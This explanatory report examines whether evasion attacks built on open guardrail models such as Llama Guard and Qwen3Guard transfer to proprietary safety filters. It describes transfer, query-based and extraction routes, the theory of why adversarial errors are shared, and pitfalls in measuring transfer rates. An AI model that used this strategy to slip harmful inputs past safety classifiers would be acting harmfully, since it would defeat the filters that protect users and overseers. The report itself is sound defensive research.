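# Do attacks developed on open-source guardrail models transfer to proprietary safety classifiers?

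## Open guardrails, closed safety filters and transfer attacks

A guardrail model is a classifier, separate from an AI system's main model, that judges whether an input or output breaks a safety policy. Companies that build products on large language models run guardrails beside them to catch requests for dangerous help, hateful or sexual material, and attempts to trick the main model. An open guardrail is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run a copy. A closed filter is a proprietary safety classifier that outsiders can only query, either directly or through a product.

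In an evasion attack, someone alters a harmful input, without changing its meaning, until a classifier stops flagging it. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the altered input on one classifier, the source, and then tries it on another, the target. In this report, the source is an open guardrail and the target is a closed filter.

### How a guardrail works

A guardrail can check the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, the model's answer before it reaches the user, or the prompt and answer together. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that handles all three, as well as images, by turning every judgement into a yes/no question.

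Suppose a customer asks a garden centre's chatbot how to kill the wasps nesting in a shed. The software adds an instruction about how strict to be and a question, for instance whether the content promotes violence, and passes the bundle to the guardrail. Shieldstral writes no explanation. It computes one raw number for the word "yes" and another for "no", and converts the two into a score between 0 and 1:

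s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

With made-up values of −2 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", the score is about 0.03. Calvi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, so the question goes through to the main model, which drafts a reply about waiting until dusk and treating the entrance of the nest. The guardrail then runs again. If its input is only the reply, which gives instructions for killing something unnamed after dark, the score may well rise. If the input also includes the question, which mentions wasps, the score stays low and the customer gets the answer.

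Lowering a guardrail's threshold for flagging messages catches more harmful ones but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. An attack that gets past the guardrail can still fail if the main model, which is also trained to refuse harmful requests, refuses it or can't understand the garbled input.

Some guardrails are content classifiers, which flag subject matter such as violence, self-harm or weapons. Others are attack detectors, which flag attempts to manipulate the model, whatever the subject. These attempts include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round the main model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an input (often in a web page or document the model reads) to make the model do something its user or operator did not intend. A content classifier may still flag an input that evades an attack detector, and results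 for one kind of guardrail are weak evidence about the other.

The policy can vary as well. Many guardrails come with a fixed list of forbidden categories, but others take the policy as part of the input, so the operator can rewrite it. Calvi and colleagues explain that this is useful because content that suits a cybersecurity research tool could do real damage on a mental health support platform. Two operators running the same downloaded weights may therefore disagree about whether a given message should pass.

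### Open guardrails and closed filters

Meta started the best-known open guardrail family, Llama Guard, in 2023. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes the original as a version of the language model Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), that Meta retrained to output a verdict of safe or unsafe under a six-category policy. Most later guardrails are also general language models retrained to give verdicts, and checking each message requires at least one more run of a large model. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares 18 guardrails, follows the Llama Guard series up to the Llama 4 generation and lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as a reasoning model built on the company's open gpt-oss.

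Prompt Guard, also from Meta, is much smaller. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an 86-million-parameter attack detector built on a compact text encoder instead of a chat model. Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are content classifiers built like Llama Guard.

Microsoft's closed filters include Azure Prompt Shield, an attack detector sold as part of its Azure AI Content Safety service, alongside separate classifiers for hate speech and violence. OpenAI runs a closed moderation endpoint, an online service that checks content sent by developers. Stepanov and Smechov trace its classifier to work that OpenAI published in 2023, which used a single set of categories (hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence, harassment) and a mix of public and proprietary training data. AI companies also attach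 misuse classifiers to their own products. Chatbot users don't interact with these classifiers directly and notice them only when something gets blocked.

| Classifier | Maker | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Text and images | A label |
| Prompt Guard | Meta | Text | A label with a confidence value |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Text | A score |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Text | A label |
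| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Text | Written reasoning and a label |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | Text and images | A score |
| Azure Prompt Shield | Microsoft | Text | A label only |
| Moderation endpoint | OpenAI | Text, at its 2022 release | A flag and a score for each category, at its 2022 release |
| Misuse classifiers on Claude Fable | Anthropic | Requests to the product | An answer from a different model |

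Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, so whether an input has evaded it depends on how the tester counts that verdict. Calvi and colleagues scored the model twice, once counting "controversial" as unsafe and once as safe, and averaged the results.

Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable, has classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when these classifiers block a request, the user receives a response from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. The response is text and includes no score showing how close the request came to passing.

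### Levels of access

Security researchers classify attacks by how much of the model the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights, scores and gradients. A gradient shows how small changes to the input would change the score, and computing it requires the weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers, often just "allowed" or "blocked".

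In practice, an attacker learns much more from a score than from a bare label. Someone who sees a score fall from 0.97 to 0.91 knows that the last change helped. If the classifier returns only a label, the same change still yields "blocked", so the progress is hidden. The official output format hardly matters for a downloaded guardrail. Qwen3Guard outputs a label, but anyone with the weights can read the underlying probabilities. Some closed services also return scores, as OpenAI's endpoint did in 2022 while keeping its weights private.

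Hackett and colleagues define white-box and black-box slightly differently. They count a system as white-box if it returns confidence values and as black-box if it returns only a label or a block, so Azure Prompt Shield is black-box. They also assume that the attacker can query a black-box target without rate limits. This assumption favors the attacker, because a provider can log queries, slow them down and close accounts, all of which hinder anyone who has to learn about the system by querying it.

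Researchers can test an open guardrail on their own hardware, where its maker cannot monitor them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) downloaded ten guardrails, including models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, and ran 1,445 prompts through each on a single GPU. Young then reran the full set on five of the models in seven different prompt formats, adding about 50,000 classifications. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 85.3%. The best model, Qwen3Guard, classified 91.0% of the prompts from published collections correctly, but only 33.8% of the 145 prompts written for the study. The margin of error for a set that small is about plus or minus eight points, which is too little to explain the 57-point drop. Young suspects that some of the published prompts were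 in the training data.

### Three routes to a closed filter

An attacker can develop an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed filter. In pure transfer, the attacker gets no feedback from the closed filter while developing the attack. The filter's provider therefore sees nothing until the attempt itself, and by then the attacker may need only a handful of queries. Success depends on the two classifiers making the same mistakes, which may happen because of shared training data, for example, but is not guaranteed.

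Instead of using open models, the attacker can query the target repeatedly, changing the input slightly each time and keeping whatever gets through. This method works even if the target doesn't resemble any other model, but it takes many queries, all visible to the provider, and is slow when the target returns only a label.

The remaining route is extraction, in which the attacker trains a copy of the closed classifier. The attacker first sends the classifier many inputs, including harmless ones, records the verdicts and fits a model to them. Extraction also ends in a transfer attack, but the source is a model trained to imitate the target, and the attacker has white-box access to it. This does not require an open guardrail, although one could give the copy a better starting point.

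In transfer-assisted search, the attacker takes some guidance from the source model but still queries the target. Hackett and colleagues, who made their final disclosures to the affected companies in April 2025, tested this and a query-only attack against Azure Prompt Shield. They used 476 prompt injections and eight methods of making small changes to the wording. With queries alone, the altered inputs got past the filter 62.91% of the time, averaged over the eight methods. They then used white-box access to ProtectAI's open detector to judge which words mattered most, and sent the altered inputs to Azure as before. The success rate rose by about one to ten percentage points for seven methods and fell slightly for the eighth.

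Several of the assisted attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time, but the open model added at most ten percentage points to their success rates, and the attacker was querying the target throughout. These success rates are therefore not transfer rates from an open guardrail to a commercial filter.

### The question

An attacker can study an open guardrail on a private computer without limit and without being noticed, but nobody outside the company can inspect a closed filter. The question is whether harmful inputs that both classifiers flag, once altered until the open guardrail clears them, also get past the closed filter. This question has three parts, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

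- Does transfer happen at all? One altered input that gets past both classifiers is enough for a yes, so long as the closed filter flagged the original.
- How often does it happen? This calls for a transfer rate: of the inputs that evade the source, and that the target flags when unaltered, the share that the target clears once altered. The restriction to inputs that the target normally flags keeps out natural misses, harmful inputs that the target clears with no attack at all.
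- Does the open model add anything to what an attacker could do without it? The comparison is with querying the target directly, or with writing prompts by hand, for the same effort and the same risk of discovery.

Showing that some attacks transfer is the easiest result to get and probably the least informative, because with enough attempts, some input will get past almost any pair of classifiers. The transfer rate is more informative, but its significance depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. At a rate of 2%, a thousand altered inputs would yield about twenty that work and 980 blocked requests. A provider that monitors its accounts has a fair chance of noticing the attack before the attacker has found many of the twenty.

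The third part matters most to a developer deciding whether to publish a guardrail, who also has to weigh what defenders gain from studying the model. It is also the hardest to answer, because it needs a baseline for how often attacks succeed without a source model, and that baseline may be high. In Young's test, Qwen3Guard did very badly on prompts that Young had written in advance, without any search against the model's weights, and given to all ten models. If a closed filter had gaps that wide, an attacker would have little use for a source model.

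### Why it matters in late 2026

Access to some of the most capable AI systems now depends on their safety classifiers. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. If the filter on Fable fails, a member of the public gets something close to the restricted version.

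That filter keeps changing, so a transfer rate measured against one version might not hold for the next. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published when Fable 5 launched in June, described cautious safeguards that would sometimes catch harmless requests and would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A jailbreak of the new model then led the US government to impose export controls. By 1 July, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure applies only to that technique. In November, Help Net Security reported about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

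On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage in full. The pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. The main reasons for that delay were to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the passage on classifiers, Amodei did not say what was wrong with them or mention any particular attack, so the pause is not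 evidence for or against transfer from open models.

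## Why an error in one classifier can recur in another

Different neural networks often make related mistakes, which can give an input altered to get past one safety classifier a better chance of getting past another. In 2013, researchers working on image recognition found that pictures they had altered to fool one network also tended to fool networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on a different set of pictures.

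Security researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. The experiments behind the theory mostly used small image classifiers and malware detectors from before 2020, along with some recent language models, so applying the results to guardrails means reasoning by analogy.

### A linear example

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two of these classifiers flag anything that scores above 0, and both give a certain harmful input a score of 2.0. Each has a weight vector (the list of its weights) of length 1. An attacker who can see the weights of one classifier, the source, lowers its score the most for a given amount of change by moving the input in the direction opposite to the source's weight vector. A move of 3 units lowers the source's score from 2.0 to −1.0, so the source no longer flags the input.

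The effect on the target depends on the angle θ between the two weight vectors:

drop in the target's score = 3 × cos θ

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At a cosine of 0.8, the target's score falls by 2.4 to −0.4, and the target makes the same error as the source. At a cosine of 0.2, the score falls by only 0.6 to 1.4, and the target still flags the input. The outcome changes at a cosine of two thirds, where the score falls to 0.

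Transfer also depends on how far the attacker moves the input. At a cosine of 0.8, moving it just over 2 units, until the source stops flagging it, lowers the target's score by about 1.6, which isn't enough to evade the target. At a cosine of 0.2, the attacker would have to move the input more than 10 units, which might change its meaning.

### Three factors

Real classifiers are rarely linear, but Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, showed that the same arithmetic holds approximately if the change to the input is small or the classifier responds smoothly. They work with the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets more wrong, and put the gradient of the loss in place of the weight vector. For an attack of size ε developed on the source,

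increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖g_target‖ × cos θ

where ‖g_target‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the source and the target are the same model, the cosine is 1 and the formula gives the effect of a white-box attack. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that survives the transfer.

The length of the target's gradient measures how vulnerable the target is to small changes in the input, whichever source model the attacker uses. If the target in the linear example had a weight vector half as long but still scored the input 2.0, the attack would lower that score by only 1.2 at a cosine of 0.8, and would fail. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, depends on both models, so a different source model can raise or lower it.

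The remaining factor, the variability of the source's loss, doesn't appear in the formula. If retraining the source on a fresh sample of the same kind of data greatly changes its loss at the altered input, the attack probably exploited a quirk of the first training run, and there is little reason to expect the same quirk in the target.

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The source and target learned from separate sets of 5,900 images each, and the attacker never queried the target. Attacks tended to transfer better when the source's and target's gradients were more closely aligned. Attacks also transferred better from sources with strong regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a model's responses smooth, than from weakly regularised sources of the same type. This held even when the sources learned from only a fifth of their training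 images.

The comparison was between strong and weak regularisation within one type of model. Regularisation strength is different from the number of parameters, so the result does not show that a small open guardrail, such as Prompt Guard, makes a better source than a large one.

### Why two models line up

The formula doesn't explain why the gradients of two separately trained models should point the same way. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for an explanation in the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one answer to another. They trained two networks on handwritten digits and counted, for each image, how many attack directions at right angles to one another led to an error. On average, about 44 directions fooled the source network, and about 25 of those also fooled the target. With a pair of convolutional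 networks, a design better suited to images, only about 15 directions fooled the source, and about two of those transferred.

They also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. In the attack direction, the source's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the original image, and the two models' boundaries were 0.32 units apart. Training the target on adversarial examples, a common defence, widened the gap to 0.63. The attacks moved each image by up to 5 units, enough to cross both boundaries with or without this training.

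Attackers can exploit some of these shared errors without a source model. Tramèr and colleagues took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7 and shifted each test image along the line between the two averages, away from its own class. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. They did the same with Android malware, changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes/no features on average, and accuracy fell from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. Anyone with similar data could have computed these shifts. If closed filters have such weaknesses, publishing a guardrail's weights adds little to what an attacker can already do with a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts.

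### Predictive but fragile features

The best-known explanation of transfer comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, and the correct label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A useful feature is fragile if an attacker's small changes δ can reverse the agreement:

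E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] < 0

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that improves its accuracy, even a fragile one. Suppose most of the harmful prompts in a public training set happen to be short and most of the harmless ones long. Using length would help two guardrails trained on that set to score well, even though length has nothing to do with harm, and both would tend to miss the same long harmful prompts.

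To show that fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues used photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each picture very slightly until a network put it in a wrong class, chosen by a fixed rule so that all the dogs, for example, became cats. They then labelled each picture with its wrong class. To a person, the photographs simply look mislabelled. A new network trained on them still classified 43.7% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Only the alterations linked the pictures to their new labels in a way that also held for unaltered photographs, so they must have contained features that help to recognise real cats.

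Attacks transfer between separately trained networks if the networks learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. Attacks from the original network worked most often against the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

### Objections and replies

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that don't transfer. They fooled the network Nakkiran built them for 98.6% of the time, but fooled a newly trained network of the same design only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack transferred 52.1% of the time. With a different limit on the size of the change, the transfer rates were 1.7% for Nakkiran's examples and 82.5% for the standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with the non-transferring examples, the new network classified only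 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% with the standard attack.

Many errors are therefore specific to one network. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and pointed out that the new network learned nothing about real pictures from examples that didn't transfer. This is a good reply, because the shared-feature account predicts that result. Nakkiran's result still matters for guardrails, because an attack can work almost every time on the source and almost never on the target. However, producing such attacks took deliberate effort, as Nakkiran used ten additional networks to steer the search away from errors they shared.

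Another objection, from Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), is that the new network in the mislabelling experiment may have learned from faint traces of ordinary, robust features in the altered pictures, such as a hint of a cat's ear. In a version of the experiment with randomly chosen wrong labels, Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to such traces. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the fixed-rule version was designed with this problem in mind. If every dog is labelled "cat", the robust features of dogs point to the wrong answer, and a network that relied on them would do badly on ordinary photographs. The 43.7% result comes from the fixed-rule version, so Goh's objection does not undermine it.

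Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that fragile features are much less useful to image models trained without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of a picture. They concluded that the features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Attacks that exploit a shortcut can still transfer, provided both classifiers use it. But if Li and colleagues are right, sharing training data may not be enough, and the two classifiers may also need to have been trained in similar ways. Most open guardrails were, since their makers retrained general language models on labelled examples.

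More recent work proposes a cause inside the network, called superposition. Networks represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap and changing one also changes others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks exploit this overlap, and that models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. In small artificial networks, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of concepts in different models became more similar. The paper presents this as an addition to the older explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes a stronger case for superposition as a cause, with experiments in toy models and one standard image classifier, but the experiments could not control superposition in the image classifier.

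It matters little for closed filters which explanation is correct. Under both, models share errors because they were trained in similar ways, and a single model can also have errors of its own.

### What changes for text

An attacker can change every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to see, but the smallest possible change to text replaces, adds or removes a whole character. Language models also read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. A gradient can point in a direction where there is no token. The attacker then has to choose an available token, which is often so far away that the gradient's linear approximation becomes unreliable.

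The closest evidence in the older experiments comes from Android malware. Demontis and colleagues described each app by 5,000 yes/no features, such as whether it asks for a certain permission. To keep the malware working, the attacker could only add features. In tests on 1,000 malicious apps, with up to 30 features added to each, the main findings from the digit experiments held, including the link between gradient alignment and transfer. So transfer doesn't require tiny, continuous changes. But adding a word to a sentence may change its meaning, whereas adding a permission to an app leaves the rest of it working.

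Two classifiers may also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. One tokenizer might treat "greenhouse" as a single token and another as "green" and "house", so a small change of spelling could affect one token in the source classifier and several in the target, or the reverse. Attacks that depend on how a particular tokenizer splits a word will probably transfer poorly to a classifier with a different one, while attacks that change whole phrases will probably be less affected.

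Text does have one property that helps transfer: every language model takes the same input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, compare attacks on a model's input with attacks on its internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes along the way. They consider two networks that give the same answer to every input but whose representations are rotated relative to each other. An attack on the input transfers perfectly, since the networks compute the same function. If the attacker instead changes the first network's representations and applies the same change to the second, the fraction of the damage that carries over is again a cosine. For a random rotation in H dimensions, its typical size is about

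√(2 / (πH))

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has a width of 4,096 dimensions, that comes to about 0.012. An attack of 3 units would move the target's score by less than 0.04, and would be as likely to raise it as to lower it.

Outsiders can't access the internals of a closed filter, so their text attacks are limited to the kind that can transfer. It is less clear whether image attacks transfer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that in models that attach an image encoder to a language model, an image acts more like a change to the representations than like ordinary input. This would explain why two earlier studies found that image jailbreaks failed to transfer. Guardrails built this way may therefore share fewer errors on altered images than on altered text.

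### Causes of a shared error

An input may get past two classifiers for different reasons. Some errors come from the particular parameter values that one model's training produced, and would disappear if the developer retrained it from a different random start. Others come from something the two classifiers share.

| Cause of the error | Which other classifiers share it | When a closed filter would share it |
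|---|---|---|
| One model's parameters | Copies and close derivatives | If it runs the same or nearly the same weights |
| Base model | Others retrained from the same base | If its provider started from that base |
| Training data | Others trained on the same prompts, or on labels from the same source | If its provider used the same public collections |
| Preprocessing | Systems that clean or shorten text in the same way | If it uses similar software |
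| A gap in the policy | Any classifier whose policy has the same gap | If its policy has the gap, whatever the model |

Two classifiers can make the same error because their systems preprocess text in the same way. If both systems cut long documents at the same length, neither classifier receives the rest, so both miss any harmful content there regardless of their weights. Changing the preprocessing software would fix this error, since retraining the classifiers wouldn't restore the missing text.

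Two classifiers can also make the same error because their policies have the same gap. For example, if two online marketplaces forbid the sale of prescription medicines but don't mention swaps, a seller can get past both filters by rewriting an advert as an offer to swap the pills for a gift card, even if the filters share no data or code. Each classifier has applied its policy correctly, so the error is in the policies rather than in the models. The seller could have found the gap by reading the rules, without access to any weights.

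Shared training data is probably the hardest cause to rule out, since even OpenAI used some public data in its moderation work. Two companies' classifiers can learn the same fragile features from the same public dataset, even if the companies never work together.

### Predictions for closed filters

Under any of these accounts, an attack should transfer best to a closed filter that runs a lightly modified copy of the open guardrail. Transfer should be weaker if the two share only a base model or training data, and weaker still if the base model, data and policy all differ. For example, if OpenAI built a closed filter from the same base as gpt-oss-safeguard, then gpt-oss-safeguard should be a better source of attacks on it than another company's guardrail. Transfer between an attack detector and a content classifier should be poor even if they share a base. Extraction should raise the transfer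 rate by pushing the cosine towards 1.

Experiments on language models partly support these predictions. Gupta and colleagues developed text jailbreaks on two models at a time from a set of 16 that can read both images and text. The success rate of a single attack on the other 14 models ranged from 0 to 100%. There was some sign that attacks transferred better to models built on the same language model.

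*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal representations of 13 language models with the rate at which jailbreaks transferred between them. Within a model family, jailbreaks transferred more often between models with more similar representations, with a rank correlation of +0.91 (+1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Between families the correlation was −0.34, and three other measures of similarity also gave negative correlations. An attacker choosing among open guardrails from unrelated families therefore can't assume that the one most similar to the target is the best one for developing attacks.

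Wertheizer and colleagues also tried to prevent transfer by retraining models so that their representations of harmful prompts moved away from those of another model. For Mistral, the success rate of transferred attacks fell from 36% to 1.1%. This suggests that a provider could make a closed filter harder to attack from open models by deliberately making it different from them. However, the result can't be credited to the separation alone, because the retraining had other goals, including one that encouraged refusals. They added these goals because moving the representations apart stopped nearly all the attacks on its own but also garbled harmless answers. When the attacker worked directly on the retrained Llama 3, one of the attacks that rephrase a request at the level of meaning still succeeded 42% of the time, down from 50%. If rewording depends less on shared internals, a filter with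 an unusual design may still be vulnerable to it.

The theory can't be used to quantify transfer when the target's design is unknown. In the linear example, the result depended on the target's starting score, its threshold, the length of its weight vector and the angle between the two vectors. The provider of a closed filter doesn't have to reveal any of these, and Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't measure gradient alignment directly without access to the target. The filter might also consist of several classifiers, and an attack would then have to get past all of them.

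An attack may fail to transfer between two classifiers even when both are accurate and both can be fooled. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell images of 3s from images of 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then added a small pattern to two pixels in the centre of each image, which the quadratic model could use and the linear model couldn't. Small changes could still fool both models, but an attack on one no longer worked on the other. A closed filter may likewise rely on a signal that no open guardrail has learned.

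## How transfer is measured

Researchers don't agree on which denominator to use for a transfer rate, so the same test results can give a rate of 12% or 37%.

### The transfer rate

Let x be a harmful input and x′ its altered version. The transfer rate is a conditional probability:

transfer rate = P(target clears x′, given that source clears x′ and target flags x)

Suppose 120 altered inputs evade the source. The tester submits the 120 originals to the target, which misses 25 of them. The tester drops these natural misses and submits the altered versions of the other 95. The target clears 19, so the transfer rate is 19/95, or 20%. Because the sample is small, the Wilson 95% interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, is wide, from about 13% to 29%.

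A tester who never submits the originals can't tell which inputs to drop. If the target also clears the altered versions of all 25 natural misses, the result is 44/120, or 37%, even though more than half of those 44 inputs would have got through without an attack.

Published studies calculate transfer rates with different denominators. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), which tests prompt injections against AI agents that browse the web, divides by the number of tasks on which the attack succeeded against the source model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), which studies jailbreaks that work on both a large and a small language model, divides by the total number of prompts tested. A tester could also divide by the number of inputs that the target flags before they are altered, whether or not the altered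 versions evaded the source.

To compare these choices, suppose the attacker in the example started with 200 inputs and failed to get the other 80 past the source. The target flags 65 of those 80 before the changes and still flags all 65 afterward.

| What the denominator counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that evade the source and that the target flags unaltered | 19/95 | 20% |
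| All inputs that evade the source | 44/120 | 37% |
| All inputs that the target flags unaltered | 19/160 | 12% |
| All inputs attacked | 44/200 | 22% |

The 12% covers all attack attempts, including those that failed on the source model, while the 20% covers only those that succeeded there. The 37% and the 22% both combine the effect of the attack with misses the target would have made without it.

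Attacks developed on a more robust model can transfer at a higher rate yet leave the attacker with fewer working inputs, because fewer of them beat that model. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, injections that beat GPT-5 also beat other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that beat the less robust DeepSeek-R1. If 1,000 attempts produced 20 evasions on a robust model and 500 on a less robust one, transfer rates of 80% and 40% would give 16 and 200 working inputs, respectively.

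Some targets also give different answers to the same input. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an analysis of a public competition, reports a success rate of 50% or more for attacks rerun on the Claude and GPT families. Because reruns on such models can fail, even an exact copy of the source might not give a transfer rate of 100%. A tester can find the highest transfer rate to realistically expect by submitting the altered inputs to the source a second time.

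### Natural misses

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested ten prompts that a gradient-based attack had got past one safety classifier on four others, all versions of a related model saved at different stages of training. The classifier scored the altered prompt as safe in 14 of the 40 prompt-classifier pairs, an apparent transfer rate of 35%. But in 12 of those 14, it had already scored the unaltered prompt as safe. The attack changed the verdict in only two (7%) of the 28 pairs where the classifier had flagged the original.

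Even the 7% estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval would be about 2% to 23% if the 28 pairs were independent, but they aren't, because they reuse the same ten prompts.

The natural misses also produced misleading evidence that confident classifiers resist transfer. Classifiers that had been at least 99% sure the original was unsafe cleared the altered version in 1 of 23 cases, while less confident ones did so in 13 of 17, a difference with a p-value below one in a million. But in 12 of those 17 cases, the classifier had scored the original as safe from the start. Without them, the comparison is 1 of 23 against 1 of 5, which Leong considers too few cases to test whether confident classifiers resist transfer.

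The correction isn't always so large. When an attacker with white-box access to two classifiers targeted both at once, both cleared 11 of 20 prompts (55%). Among the 13 prompts that both had flagged at first, the attack succeeded on 6 (46%).

In a similar case from radio engineering, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *CITADEL*, built a detector for the jamming of wireless sensors in factories. They developed attacks on substitute models trained on similar data, then tried them on the detector with 4,096 samples for each of seven types of jamming. The strongest attack got past the detector 0.37% of the time on average, and at most 1.95% of the time, for a type of jamming that comes in short bursts. The detector missed about 5% of that type even without an attack, so the 1.95% can't be credited to the attack.

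### What the attacker learns from the target

Once the attacker can query the target, the success rate alone says little about the value of the source model.

Success rate alone can hide how much source models help an attacker who can also query the target. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with image classifiers. An attacker who could query the target and see its scores fooled it on every image, after an average of 2,317 queries. They then let the attacker first try images altered using four source models, and query the target only about those that failed. The success rate stayed at 100%, while the average number of queries fell by 95%, to 117. Evaluating transfer-assisted search therefore requires comparing query counts at equal success rates, or success rates at equal query counts.

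Attacks that query the target can also succeed far more often than transferred attacks. In the jamming study, an attack that queried the detector 2,000 times per sample got 11.0% of the burst signals through, compared with 1.95% for transferred attacks.

It is easy to mistake picking the best candidate on the target for pure transfer. Suppose an attacker uses the source to prepare 20 versions of each input, submits all 20 to the target and counts the input as a success if any version gets through. The attacker never revised a version in response to the target, but did use the target's verdicts to choose the winner. If each version has a 5% chance and the chances are independent, the success rate per input is

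1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Versions of the same input tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. The same applies when an attacker practises on a proxy pipeline (a copy of the expected defence built from open parts) and then submits a batch of the best candidates to the real service.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this kind of mismatch in published work on Llama 2, a model from 2023. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but its own method had 392 tries at each prompt and the rival had one. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

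They also tested repetition alone by sampling 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered prompts. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best scored 88% with about 50 tries and most of the others scored below 60%, though the two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. This kind of repetition can't work against a guardrail that always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it may work against one that writes out its reasoning first.

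### A test without feedback

Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, built adversarial examples without any access to the target classifiers, which look for attacks in network traffic records. Li trained a source model on public data, altered records to fool it, and then gave them to seven language models and two conventional classifiers. Every target that handled a given dataset received the same altered records. Li measured transfer as a share of the records that the target had classified correctly before the changes. This excludes records the target already got wrong but includes altered records that failed to fool the source model.

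Because the inputs were identical, differences in the results must come from the targets. On one dataset, of traffic from smart devices, the altered records fooled the language models 54.0% of the time on average, a classifier built from decision trees 7.5% of the time, and a small neural network 1.4% of the time. On another dataset, they fooled the decision trees more often (44.1%) than the language models (30.8%), so a ranking of targets from one dataset may not hold for another. Li also warns against concluding that the neural network is robust, because the source model was built from decision trees and its attacks may have suited a neural network badly.

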